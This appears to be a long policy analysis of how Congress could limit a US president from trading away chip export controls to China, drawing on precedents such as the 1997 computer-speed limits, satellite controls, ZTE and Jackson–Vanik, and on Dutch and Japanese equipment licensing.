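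A president would find it harder to leave a chip law unenforced than the TikTok ban. Not enforcing the ban preserved a service that about 170 million Americans already used, so few members of Congress wanted to make the president shut it down. Allowing Blackwell sales would give Chinese companies something new, and most Americans favour strict limits on such sales. But if a president allowed them anyway, Congress would have more to lose from a delay, because a later administration could not retrieve chips from China, whereas it could still have enforced the TikTok law.

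### Who could sue?

If BIS issued a licence that the law forbade, anyone challenging it in federal court would need standing, which means a concrete injury that the licence caused and that the court could remedy. Concern for national security would not qualify. The Supreme Court held in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) that individual members of Congress generally cannot sue over a loss of legislative power.

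A whole chamber might have a better chance of getting a court to hear its case. In 2020 a federal appeals court let the House sue over Trump's spending on a border wall, but the Supreme Court set that ruling aside after the dispute had ended. The wall case was about Congress's control of federal spending, which a chip licence would not involve. The Democratic majorities that take over in January could authorise a lawsuit, but they could not count on a court hearing it.

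Companies have more concrete injuries. AMD could complain that an unlawful licence gave Nvidia sales that AMD could not make. An American AI developer could argue that it lost chips to a Chinese rival or faced stronger competition. But these companies would have to prove that the licence caused the harm, and they might not want to sue the government that decides their own licence applications.

Even a plaintiff with standing would face ECRA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act. H.R. 6875 would add its new section to the part of ECRA that the exemption covers. The main remaining claim would be that an official acted wholly outside the statute, which the Supreme Court in 2025 compared to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. Licensing a banned chip would be an unusually clear case of acting outside the statute, but a doubtful certification probably would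 not. Congress could improve plaintiffs' odds by allowing court review and letting injured competitors sue.

A decision not to prosecute is even harder to challenge. Courts usually leave such decisions to the executive, and in 2023 the Supreme Court held that Texas and Louisiana had no standing to demand more immigration arrests.

### Would exporters take the risk?

Apple and Google removed TikTok from their app stores at the deadline and restored it on 13 February 2025, after the attorney general gave them written assurances. In theory, they faced $850 billion in penalties, or $5,000 for each of 170 million users. In letters released that July, the Justice Department told companies that they had not broken the law and that it was permanently giving up any claims against them. It also cited the president's constitutional duties in national security and foreign affairs. Nobody has tested whether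 such a letter would bind a later administration.

A chip exporter with a questionable licence would be in a stronger legal position than one with no licence, because it could argue that it relied on the government's decision. Courts sometimes accept reliance on official assurances as a defence. The argument would be strong if the only flaw was a generous certification by BIS, but weaker if the statute plainly required BIS to deny the licence, because the company's lawyers would know that.

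An exporter with no licence and only a promise of non-enforcement would be taking a much larger risk. Wilful violations of ECRA can bring up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction, so an illegal sale of $1 billion could bring a $2 billion penalty. BIS can also bar a company from exporting. The government usually has five years to bring a case, so if a company shipped chips in December 2028, the next administration could prosecute it at any point in its four-year term. Trump could pardon crimes committed before the pardon, but not later ones.

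A chipmaker would also need its factories, memory suppliers, shippers and banks to accept the risk, and some of them could refuse. Nvidia has little reason to take that risk, because China is now such a small part of its business and congressional investigators are already examining its records. A president could probably get chips to China with a generously certified licence, but would struggle to do so just by promising to ignore a ban.

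### Waiting for the ban to end

A president could also wait for a temporary ban to expire. He or she could legally agree in 2027 to supply Blackwell chips in the second half of 2028 if the ban was due to end before then. China would have to trust Congress not to extend the ban, which lawmakers could do in the defence bill due in December 2027. The president could veto an extension, but would again have to reject the whole bill.

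Waiting also makes the president's offer less valuable. Blackwell chips began shipping in late 2024, and by mid-2028 they would be well behind Nvidia's best products, much as the H200 was when BIS relaxed its rules in January 2026. China might still want them in large numbers, but it would concede less for a promise of old chips than for access to current ones.

### Four kinds of clause

Clauses that limit a president's export decisions differ mainly in who must win a vote. The table ranks them from hardest to easiest to evade, assuming every member votes.

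| Clause | What it takes to stop a concession | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ban | 218 representatives or 41 senators can block repeal | Wait for it to expire, or redefine the product |
| Approval required | 218 representatives or 51 senators can refuse approval; 41 senators if they can filibuster | Argue that the deal does not need approval |
| Disapproval allowed | 290 representatives and 67 senators must override a veto | Veto the resolution |
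| Report only | No vote can stop it, short of a new law | Send a thin report and proceed |

The largest gap is between the approval requirement in the second row and the disapproval clause in the third, because if Congress does nothing, a deal that needs approval is blocked, while a deal subject only to disapproval goes ahead. A flat ban ranks first because it includes no special procedure for lifting it, but a permanent approval requirement could bind future presidents more tightly than an 18-month ban.

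Informal understandings rank below all four. In 2025, the administration twice went ahead with arms transfers despite congressional holds, according to the Stimson Center's *Eroding What's Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight*.

Under the December compromise, the easiest way for a president to offer China more computing power would be to offer more H200-class chips.

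## What happened when Congress wrote earlier controls into law?

In 1997 Congress passed a law limiting computer exports to China based on the computers' speed, as the AI OVERWATCH Act would. A year later it put commercial satellites under the rules for arms exports. In 2018 the Senate tried to undo a concession that President Trump had made to the Chinese company ZTE during trade talks. Of these measures, the Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974 went furthest in making a president's offer depend on another government's behavior, though it dealt with Soviet trade in general.

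### A speed limit for computers

In the 1990s US officials measured a computer's power in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Exporters needed a licence for computers above 195 MTOPS in 1992 and above 1,500 from 1994. In 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. China, Russia, India and Pakistan were in tier 3, where exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers and above 7,000 to civilian buyers.

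The looser rules soon caused problems. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes how Russia reportedly evaded the licence rules to get 16 IBM computers for the site where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. A Sun Microsystems machine also turned up at a Chinese military research institute in Changsha.

Congress responded in the defence act for 1998, which became law in November 1997. Anyone exporting a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country had to notify the Commerce Department, which passed the notice to the other departments within a day. If any objected in writing within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. Commerce also had to check every such computer after delivery.

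The president could raise the 2,000 limit, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. The report had to cover three subjects:

- whether other countries sold computers of the same speed
- every military use for such computers
- how those uses would affect US national security

The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, did not require Congress to approve the new limit. If Congress did nothing, the limit changed when the time ran out. The act was much stricter about countries. It barred the president from removing a nuclear-weapon state outside NATO from the list, so China and Russia had to stay on it.

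### Five increases in just over two years

| Report to Congress | New limit (MTOPS) | Took effect |
|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | 6,500 | January 2000 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | February 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | March 2001 |
| December 2001 | 190,000 | March 2002 |

By March 2002 the limit was 95 times the original 2,000. A House committee held a hearing during the first waiting period (House of Representatives, 1999), but Congress did not stop that increase or any of the next four. Clinton sent his second report about three weeks after the first increase took effect, and his third about two weeks after the second increase did. In October 2000 Congress cut the waiting period to 60 days.

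Congress's own auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), repeatedly found the reports inadequate. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) concluded that both of that year's reports covered only selected military uses and did not explain how those uses would affect national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) made similar criticisms of the report on the 85,000 limit. The December 2001 report predicted that computers at the new limit would be widely available by early 2002, and named ten manufacturers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only Unisys was making such computers when GAO contacted the manufacturers. Commerce rejected GAO's criticism, and the increase remained in place.

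The administration still had a reasonable technical argument. By 1999 engineers had linked ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, far above the 28,000 limit that Clinton announced the following year. By 2004 a new desktop typically reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the original limit would have covered office equipment. But a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that a cluster was less capable than a single powerful machine, and officials at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. Limits on the largest machines may therefore still have had some value after 2000, and the president's reports should have examined whether they did.

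The law did keep one president from going further. In January 2001 Clinton said he favoured ending controls on these computers altogether, but he kept them because the statute required them. He recommended that his successor seek repeal, but the House voted against repeal in May 2003, 217 to 207.

In April 2006 BIS replaced MTOPS, the measure the procedure was written for, with weighted teraflops, which count trillions of calculations per second and adjust for the type of processor (Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006)). Presidents kept reporting to Congress under the same procedure. The report of June 2016 preceded an increase in the control threshold from 8.0 to 12.5 weighted teraflops, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016). A year later Trump delegated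 the reporting to the Commerce secretary.

### Inspections in China

Presidents cited technological change to justify the increases, and there is little sign that they asked China for anything in return. But the law may have helped the US obtain checks on delivered computers. China had refused to allow these until 1998, when it signed an agreement on visits. The 1997 act had just made the checks compulsory, so US negotiators could plausibly argue that future sales depended on them.

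The inspections were limited in practice. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* found that, across all tier 3 countries, Commerce had checked 104 of the 390 computers (about 27%) that needed a check in the law's first year. In January 2002 a Commerce official testified to a backlog of around 700 and said that China had denied access to advanced computers with potential military uses.

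The increases caused some friction with allies. The US set the 190,000 limit without the agreement of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of countries (33 at the time) that coordinates controls on arms and on goods with military uses. State Department officials told GAO that this could make it harder to agree on other controls.

### Satellites on the arms list

In the 1990s American manufacturers sent commercial satellites to China for launch on Chinese rockets. Two of the manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, were accused of passing on technology that could improve China's missiles. Congress put satellites on the US Munitions List, the list of arms whose export the State Department controls. The change was part of the defence act for 1999 and took effect on 15 March 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003).

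The same act requires the president to certify, at least 15 days before any export of missile technology to China, that the export will not "measurably improve" the country's missile or space launch capabilities (U.S. Congress' *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522*).

Presidents could still bargain over satellites under these rules, because sanctions laws passed after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 let the president approve individual exports by waiver. In November 2000 the Clinton administration offered to resume processing satellite licences, and China promised not to help other countries build missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. The following September the Bush administration concluded that a Chinese company had supplied missile technology to Pakistan, and imposed sanctions that blocked satellite exports. By October 2003 China had gone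 three years without a commercial satellite launch, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2003).

That exchange is the closest precedent here for trading chips for AI commitments, since the US offered technology for a security promise that was hard to verify. The broken promise did the US little harm because no president had issued a satellite waiver since 1998.

### What the satellite rules cost

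Under the arms rules, a foreign satellite with even one American component needed US permission for export, which gave foreign companies a reason to avoid American parts. Thales Alenia Space, a European manufacturer, advertised satellites that it said had none, and China launched several of them starting in 2005.

Sources disagree on how much business American companies lost. *The Myth of ITAR-Free*, from the think tank CSIS, cites a study in which the US share of satellite manufacturing fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. (ITAR is the set of regulations for items on the Munitions List.) A Breaking Defense article, also citing CSIS, reports that the US share of "space commerce" fell from about 70% to less than 30% by 2008. It adds an industry estimate that the US lost $21 billion in satellite revenue between 1999 and 2009, along with about 9,000 jobs a year.

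The percentages may not measure the same market, and none of these figures isolates the effect of the law. American manufacturers already faced new foreign competitors and unfavourable exchange rates when the rules tightened. The $21 billion figure comes from the Aerospace Industries Association, which represents companies that wanted looser rules. The law probably reduced American companies' sales, because it gave buyers a clear reason to buy elsewhere, but the evidence doesn't justify blaming it for the whole decline.

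Congress eventually accepted that the rules were too broad. It asked for a risk assessment, and the resulting *Final Report to Congress* (2012), from the Departments of Defense and State, identified two types of satellite that did not belong on the arms list. The defence act for 2013 let the president return satellites to Commerce's control, and the administration moved most commercial ones in 2014.

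The same act that eased exporters' problems in allied markets kept a ban on satellite exports to China, although the president can waive it case by case in the national interest. Kevin Wolf, who ran export controls at Commerce during the reform, told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that there was "effectively a complete embargo". The embargo covers foreign-made satellites that contain even one specially designed American component.

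### ZTE in 2018

ZTE had admitted selling American goods illegally to Iran and North Korea, and had then broken the terms of its settlement. In April 2018 Commerce barred American companies from supplying it. ZTE relied on American parts, so it soon stopped its main operations. Trump, who was negotiating with China over trade, told Commerce to find a way to keep the company in business. In June the department agreed to lift the ban in return for a $1 billion fine, new management and American compliance monitors.

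Senators Tom Cotton, Chris Van Hollen and Chuck Schumer added an amendment to the Senate's defence bill to restore the ban on ZTE, despite lobbying by Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross, according to WHYY's *Senators move to reverse Trump’s deal lifting sanctions on China’s ZTE*. The amendment would also have stopped the president from easing penalties on any Chinese telecoms company until 30 days after he certified that the company had obeyed US law for a year and was cooperating with investigators. The Senate passed the bill on 18 June by 85 to 10.

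Commerce lifted the ZTE ban on 13 July, while the two chambers were still negotiating the final text. *US Senate Republicans drop bid to block Trump's ZTE deal* (2018) reports that a week later Senate Republicans gave up trying to reverse that decision. The final bill only stopped the federal government from using ZTE products, according to Defense Daily.

Accounts differ on why the senators gave way. *Congress Caves to Trump in Fight Over China's ZTE* (2018) cites congressional sources who described heavy White House lobbying. The negotiators themselves cited an unfavourable cost estimate from the Congressional Budget Office, but one source thought Democrats were happy to use it "as cover". Senator Marco Rubio blamed a trade within the bill, in which negotiators gave up the ZTE ban to get stronger reviews of foreign investment (MeriTalk, 2018). These explanations are compatible, since negotiators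 who need to give something up have an obvious choice in a provision the White House strongly opposes.

The US seems to have gained little from China by sparing ZTE. The first large US tariffs on Chinese goods took effect on 6 July, and China retaliated the same day. Later that month the American chipmaker Qualcomm abandoned its purchase of the Dutch company NXP because China had not approved it.

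Trump had already settled ZTE's terms when the Senate voted on its amendment, and nothing in the later trade dispute suggests that the amendment led Beijing to concede more. At the time, some observers thought the Senate had strengthened his position, which is plausible in principle. Mario Mancuso, a former Commerce official, argued that the amendment "reminds the Chinese that they should work with him" (*US lawmakers’ opposition to ZTE deal may have unintended silver lining for Donald Trump*, 2018).

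### Jackson–Vanik and the Soviet trade agreement

In August 1972 the Soviet Union began making citizens who wanted to emigrate repay the cost of their education. The "diploma tax" could reach the equivalent of tens of thousands of dollars and fell mainly on Jews hoping to leave for Israel or the US. President Nixon was then negotiating a trade agreement that would give Soviet goods the same low tariffs as goods from most other countries. Congress had to pass legislation to grant the low tariffs, so it could attach a condition.

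In January 1975, an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik became law as part of the Trade Act of 1974. It denied low tariffs and government-backed credit to communist countries that restricted emigration. The president could waive the denial for a year at a time if he reported that a waiver would promote freer emigration and that he had received assurances from the other government. Congress could disapprove a renewal.

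According to *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment* (Pregelj, 2005), the Soviet Union had stopped collecting the diploma tax by late 1972, within months of the proposal. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger later obtained private assurances on emigration. In October 1974 Jackson announced that he expected at least 60,000 exit visas a year, but Soviet leaders denied having promised any number.

Moscow rejected the trade terms soon after the amendment became law, objecting to interference in its domestic affairs. The limited credit on offer may also have mattered. Soviet leaders had hoped for as much as $40 billion in American credit, according to *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*, but Congress had just capped new lending by the US Export-Import Bank at $300 million over four years. With so much less to gain than it had expected, Moscow might have rejected the terms even without the emigration condition.

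### Did the amendment get people out?

Counts of Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union vary between sources, but the broad pattern is clear.

| Year | Jewish emigrants | Context |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,000 | Before the proposal |
| 1972 | 31,300 | Diploma tax; Jackson introduces his proposal |
| 1973 | 34,800 | Congress debates the amendment |
| 1974 | 20,200 | Kissinger negotiates with Moscow and Jackson |
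| 1975 | 13,200 | Amendment becomes law; Moscow rejects the terms |
| 1977 | 16,700 | |
| 1979 | 51,320 | US and Soviet leaders sign an arms treaty |
| 1980 | Under 22,000 | After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan |
| 1984 | Under 1,000 | Poor relations with the US |
| 1990 | 213,042 | US grants the first Soviet waiver on 29 December |

Supporters credited the amendment with winning the release of many tens of thousands of Jews by showing Moscow how seriously Americans took emigration (JTA's *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations*). Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the rise in emigration in the late 1970s followed a meeting where members of Congress told the Soviet trade minister they would not change the amendment until it became easier to leave (JTA's *Soviet Jews and Camp David*).

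The timing also supports the critics. Emigration first surged before Congress had acted, fell by more than half between 1973 and 1975, and then almost stopped in the early 1980s while the law stayed the same. But the law can't explain all of the fall between 1973 and 1975, which began in 1974, before the amendment became law. The amendment probably mattered mostly when Soviet leaders wanted better relations and trade with the US, as they did in 1979 and 1990. It gave them little reason to act when relations were already bad.

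Other communist governments accepted the conditions. Romania received a waiver in April 1975, Hungary in 1978 and China in 1979. Presidents eventually granted waivers to 25 countries. Congress never overturned a renewal. After the Tiananmen killings, the House passed resolutions against China's waiver in three successive years, but the Senate did not agree. In 1992 Congress passed two bills that would have put new conditions on trade with China, but the president vetoed them and the Senate upheld both vetoes.

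The condition was hard to remove even after a country had met it. The US found Russia fully compliant in 1994, but Congress did not exempt it until December 2012. By then Vanik himself had called for repeal.

### Why some limits lasted

| Limit | What the president could still do | Outcome | What the other side gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer speed, 1997 | Raise the limit after a report and a wait | 95-fold increase by 2002 | China allowed some inspections |
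| Satellites, 1998 | Approve individual exports to China by waiver | Effectively an embargo on China | A missile promise in 2000, which the US judged broken |
| ZTE, 2018 | Everything, because Congress dropped the reversal | ZTE survived | No clear trade concession |
| Jackson–Vanik, 1974 | Waive the condition each year | Covered Russia until 2012 | End of the diploma tax; effect on later emigration disputed |

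Business interests help explain the results, along with legal wording. Presidents could waive both the satellite ban and Jackson–Vanik, but they renewed China's trade waiver every year while satellite exports stayed blocked. Many Americans benefited from normal trade with China, whereas few companies wanted to defend Chinese satellite launches after the Loral and Hughes allegations. The computer industry had a strong interest in higher limits, and one of its coalitions asked for the increase to 190,000. A Blackwell ban would be easier to keep while Nvidia earns little in China, and could face much more pressure if Beijing welcomed the chips.

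Congress also kept tighter control over which countries it named than over the computer speeds it set. China stayed on the computer list, but the speed threshold rose so often that the listing restricted less and less. The April draft of AI OVERWATCH would similarly let BIS redefine the banned chips, but only with the Operating Committee's approval, which the 1997 law did not require.

The best evidence that Congress helped a negotiator comes from 1972, when Moscow dropped the diploma tax while the amendment was still a proposal. The Soviet government could still hope to influence the final law, and the tax was a specific measure it could end at once. After the law passed, Moscow had to meet a broad, public condition to get benefits that Congress had already reduced.

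Russia waited 18 years between full compliance and exemption. China could face a similar wait under any deal that relied on Congress to lift a chip ban. A ban with a fixed expiry date would avoid that problem unless Congress extended it.

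## What do the Netherlands and Japan control?

A president can license an Nvidia chip for China without asking another government. But Dutch and Japanese companies build several of the most important machines for making such chips, and they need export licences from their own governments.

### Who makes the machines

A chip factory builds circuits in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it, develop the pattern and etch away unwanted material. The projection step, called lithography, largely determines how small the circuits can be. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm) or more. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light, which prints much finer patterns. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, put water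 between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. Japan's Nikon is its only established rival in immersion DUV machines, but sells far fewer of them. Tokyo Electron, also Japanese, supplies about 90% of the world's machines for coating wafers with a light-sensitive chemical and developing it.

| Company | Position in the market | China's share of its sales |
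|---|---|---|
| ASML | All EUV machines and most immersion DUV machines | 41% of machine sales in 2024; 33% of revenue in 2025; about 20% expected in 2026 |
| Nikon | A small share of immersion DUV machines | Not comparable, since Nikon also sells cameras |
| Tokyo Electron | Most coating and developing machines; competes with American firms in deposition and etching | 34% in the year to March 2026; 27% in the last quarter of that year |

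The value of ASML's sales to China is also falling. TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026) gives ASML's July forecast of €43–45 billion in revenue for 2026. China's share, a fifth of that, would be about €9 billion, down from nearly €11 billion in 2025. Sales to other customers have more than made up for the decline. Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026) reports that ASML had record third-quarter sales of €11.7 billion and more than doubled its profit.

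Tokyo Electron has lost business partly to Chinese competitors. 芯智讯's *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”* (2026), a Chinese article citing figures from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reports that China provided half of the company's sales at the 2024 peak. Five large Japanese toolmakers together sold 12% less to China in the year to March 2026, although the overall Chinese market barely shrank. Between 2021 and 2025, Chinese suppliers doubled their share of the country's spending on wafer-processing machines from 10% to 21%, and reached 37% in etching. They remain much weaker in lithography, so the Dutch controls should stay effective longer than most of the Japanese ones.

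### The 2023 understanding

The broad US controls of October 2022 put American toolmakers at a disadvantage to their Dutch and Japanese rivals, which could still sell to Chinese factories. In January 2023 officials from the three countries reached an understanding in Washington that the Netherlands and Japan would add their own controls, but published no text. Deloitte's *Japan Enacts New Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Technology* (2023) links Japan's rules to those discussions about further restricting exports to China.

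Each government then acted under its own law, and neither named China in its rules. No treaty commits either government to its controls, so if a later Dutch or Japanese minister granted more licences, an American president could complain or apply pressure but would have little to enforce.

### Dutch licences

The EU has a common list of civilian goods with military uses, and its members may add to the list on grounds of public security. The Dutch trade minister used this power in June 2023. The *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders*, published in the government gazette (Staatscourant, 2023), forbids exports of listed chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands to any destination outside the EU without the minister's licence.

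An exporter applies through the customs service and names the final user. The minister can attach conditions to a licence and revoke it later if foreign or security policy requires. The government used this power within months. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) disclosed that the government had partly revoked a licence for two advanced DUV models, affecting a small number of customers in China.

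The order identifies DUV machines by two measurements. One is the smallest feature a machine can print, which the order calculates as

smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. It cannot exceed 1 in air, so a 193 nm machine without water can resolve features no smaller than about 48 nm. ASML's immersion machines reach an aperture of 1.35, which gives about 36 nm. The order's 45 nm threshold therefore covers immersion machines but not the simpler dry ones.

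The other measurement is overlay, the error in lining up a new pattern with the one beneath it. Overlay matters because Chinese factories without EUV can print a fine layer in several passes, each of which has to line up with the last. The 2023 order covered machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less. The minister has since widened the list.

| In force | What came under Dutch licensing |
|---|---|
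| 1 September 2023 | Immersion DUV machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less (ASML's NXT:2000i and later models), and some deposition tools |
| 7 September 2024 | Immersion DUV machines with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nm (the NXT:1970i and 1980i) |
| 1 April 2025 | Some inspection and measuring tools, more deposition tools, software for designing DUV patterns, and upgrades that raise a listed DUV machine's output by at least 1% |

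The Dutch rules were expected to produce few licence applications, so the minister can look closely at each Chinese buyer. The government expected 24 applications at the start of the 2023 order and about 20 a year after that. For the 2024 extension, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) forecast nine at first and then five a year. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), the government stressed that the extension was "not an export ban" and that it would judge applications case by case.

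EUV machines need a licence too, and under US pressure the Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to a Chinese customer, as The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024) notes. Dutch law leaves the decision to the minister, so a future minister could grant a licence without a vote in parliament, much as a US president can under ECRA.

In 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives that an EUV machine might be operating in China despite export controls, and ASML denied it, according to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). A single machine would be useful mainly to engineers trying to copy it, because a factory needs several, along with years of parts and support.

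### How the Dutch took back two models

In October 2023 the US began restricting ASML's NXT:1970i and 1980i because they contain some American parts. The Netherlands did not yet control either model. Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for national sovereignty, and ASML had to deal with two licensing systems.

The US rule exempted machines that the exporting country controls itself. When the Netherlands added both models to its control list in September 2024, ASML could apply for export licenses from the Dutch government instead of the American one, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). The Dutch regained the decision by adopting a control that the US wanted. They can still license a sale that the US would have refused, but they know that the US has taken the decision away before.

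### Japan's 23 items

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) issued its rules on 23 May 2023, and they took effect two months later. CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* notes that they require a licence regardless of destination. But exporters can use a simpler procedure for 42 countries and territories, including the US, South Korea and Taiwan, according to Hogan Lovells' *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect*. China is not among them.

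IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* breaks down the 23 items by type:

- 11 for deposition
- 4 for lithography
- 3 for cleaning
- 3 for etching
- 1 for heat treatment
- 1 for inspection

The Japanese list is broader than the original Dutch one because Japanese companies sell machines for more stages of production. For the same reason, Japan is less often the only possible source. A Chinese factory that cannot get a Japanese deposition tool could use an American one if the US allowed it, and may be able to use a Chinese one.

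### The exemption from the December 2024 US rules

In December 2024 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to many foreign-made chipmaking machines. The rule now covers a listed machine if US technology was used directly to make it, or if it contains even one chip from a factory that uses American tools. BIS found such tools so common that it told exporters to treat any chip inside a machine as a warning sign that the rule may apply. Modern chipmaking machines contain many chips, so nearly all of them fall within the rule's technical reach.

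The restrictions apply to shipments to China and other countries under US arms embargoes, and are stricter for certain Chinese factories on the Entity List. But BIS exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, from most of the licence requirements. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) says they were exempted because their governments belong to international export control groups and can control exports of the key machines themselves. A US official quoted by Euronews (2024) said, "We need our allies on board with our controls".

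The exemption mainly covers shipments from the exempt countries. A Dutch or Japanese company still needs a US licence to send some kinds of machine from a factory in Malaysia, for example, to one of the named Chinese plants. South Korea and Taiwan are not among the 33 exempt countries.

Evertiq's *ASML assess the impact from updated export restrictions* reported that ASML could still lose sales, the company warned, if the Dutch authorities made the same security judgment as the Americans about the named Chinese plants. Six weeks later the Netherlands announced the controls on measuring tools and software that took effect in April 2025. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) does not list Chinese factories, so the minister still judges each buyer separately.

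Because BIS could end the exemption, the US has influence over Dutch and Japanese licensing even when no sale needs an American licence.

### What still reaches China, and who services it

Chinese factories can buy dry DUV machines without a Dutch licence, and immersion machines if the Dutch government approves the customer. *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that ASML's exports of immersion machines were still only partly restricted in June 2026. Some Japanese equipment falls below METI's technical thresholds, and METI can license the rest.

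Equipment approved for one factory may not stay there. TrendForce describes how Chinese companies could buy machines for plants that make older types of chip and then move them to other plants in the same group. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have already stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). In a negotiation, permission to buy more would be worth less to those two companies than continued servicing of the machines they have.

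Servicing means maintenance, repair and spare parts for installed machines. ASML's engineers do much of this work in China, where more than 300 of its systems operate. IO+ reports that without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories would make fewer working chips within 12 to 18 months. Chinese companies can stockpile spare parts and hire other technicians, but TrendForce doubts that these measures could fully replace ASML's precision components and software.

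Servicing and upgrading chipmaking equipment is also a large business. ASML earned €2.8 billion from it worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, about 30% of the company's revenue. Tokyo Electron's equivalent division took in ¥626 billion in the year to March.

The Dutch government already has legal power over much of this servicing work. Its export control list includes specially designed parts for the controlled machines and the technology needed to use them, and EU export law defines "use" to include maintenance and repair. The US restricts what American citizens and residents may do for advanced Chinese factories, but ASML can send engineers of other nationalities. The MATCH Act would extend American control over servicing.

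### Who must consent

Suppose a president promised China an EUV machine. ASML would still need a licence from the Dutch minister to sell it, even with American approval. The US could stop the sale by withholding parts or ending the Dutch exemption, because ASML makes the light source in San Diego and the machine contains much other American technology.

The table applies the same test to four products. It assumes that the machines ship from the Netherlands or Japan and that both countries keep their exemption.

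| Sale to China | Licence needed now | Could the US block it? | Could the US approve it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machine | Dutch | Yes, by withholding parts or ending the exemption | No |
| Immersion DUV machine | Dutch | Yes; it restricted two models in 2023 | No |
| Japanese coating tool on METI's list | Japanese | Yes, by ending the exemption | No |
| Nvidia H200 | American | Yes | Yes |

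Selling any of the three machines requires approval from the Dutch or Japanese government as well as the US government. Chip sales do not need Dutch or Japanese approval, so allied controls do not stop a president from trading away limits on the H200 or, if Congress allowed it, Blackwell.

The president could also get around the Japanese controls. The American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research make deposition and etching tools, which the US could license without consulting Japan. It cannot do the same with lithography, because no American company makes a comparable machine. New deposition tools would help a Chinese factory, but without better lithography it would still struggle to print the finest circuits at a reasonable cost. The Dutch licence is therefore the main allied limit on what a president could offer.

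### When Washington relaxes first

The US needed no allied licence to allow sales of the H20 in July 2025 or the H200 that December. The Dutch and Japanese governments made no prominent public objection to either decision and did not loosen their machine controls in response. The Dutch reissued their control list in November 2025 in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025).

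When Congress later tried to tighten the rules for ASML, critics complained that the US wanted to stop sales of Dutch DUV machines while Nvidia was still selling advanced chips to China, IO+ reports. The comparison is a little unfair, since a chip wears out or becomes obsolete within a few years but a lithography machine can make new chips for decades. Still, Nvidia's sales make it awkward for an American negotiator to ask the Dutch to give up their own for the sake of a common policy.

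Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, said in May 2026 that "every country is responsible for its own laws", according to Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*. He was resisting pressure to tighten export controls, but he could refuse an American request to loosen them on the same principle. In June he signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to reduce dependence on Chinese technology and minerals. Japan was a founding member. The group's commitments are non-binding, so the Dutch kept control of their licences.

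If a president relaxed the US controls on machines, the Dutch would have a reason to follow, because ASML would want the business, particularly if its American competitors in measuring equipment were selling freely. But the Dutch justify their rules by the risk that Chinese forces will use the chips, and an American concession would not reduce that risk. ASML is also growing fast enough without China that the government could bear the cost of refusing. A president might still persuade the Dutch to approve a few DUV sales, since the US has influenced their licensing before. An EUV sale would be much harder to secure, because it would reverse the longest-standing part of Dutch policy.

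### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers, provides the best evidence of what happens to an ally when the US drops a control. BIS put its Chinese owner, Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024. The listing did not directly affect Nexperia at the time (van Gerven 2024, *ASM, ASML and Nexperia not impacted by new US semicon export crackdown*). The affiliates rule of 29 September 2025 extended the listing to Nexperia because Wingtech owned the whole company.

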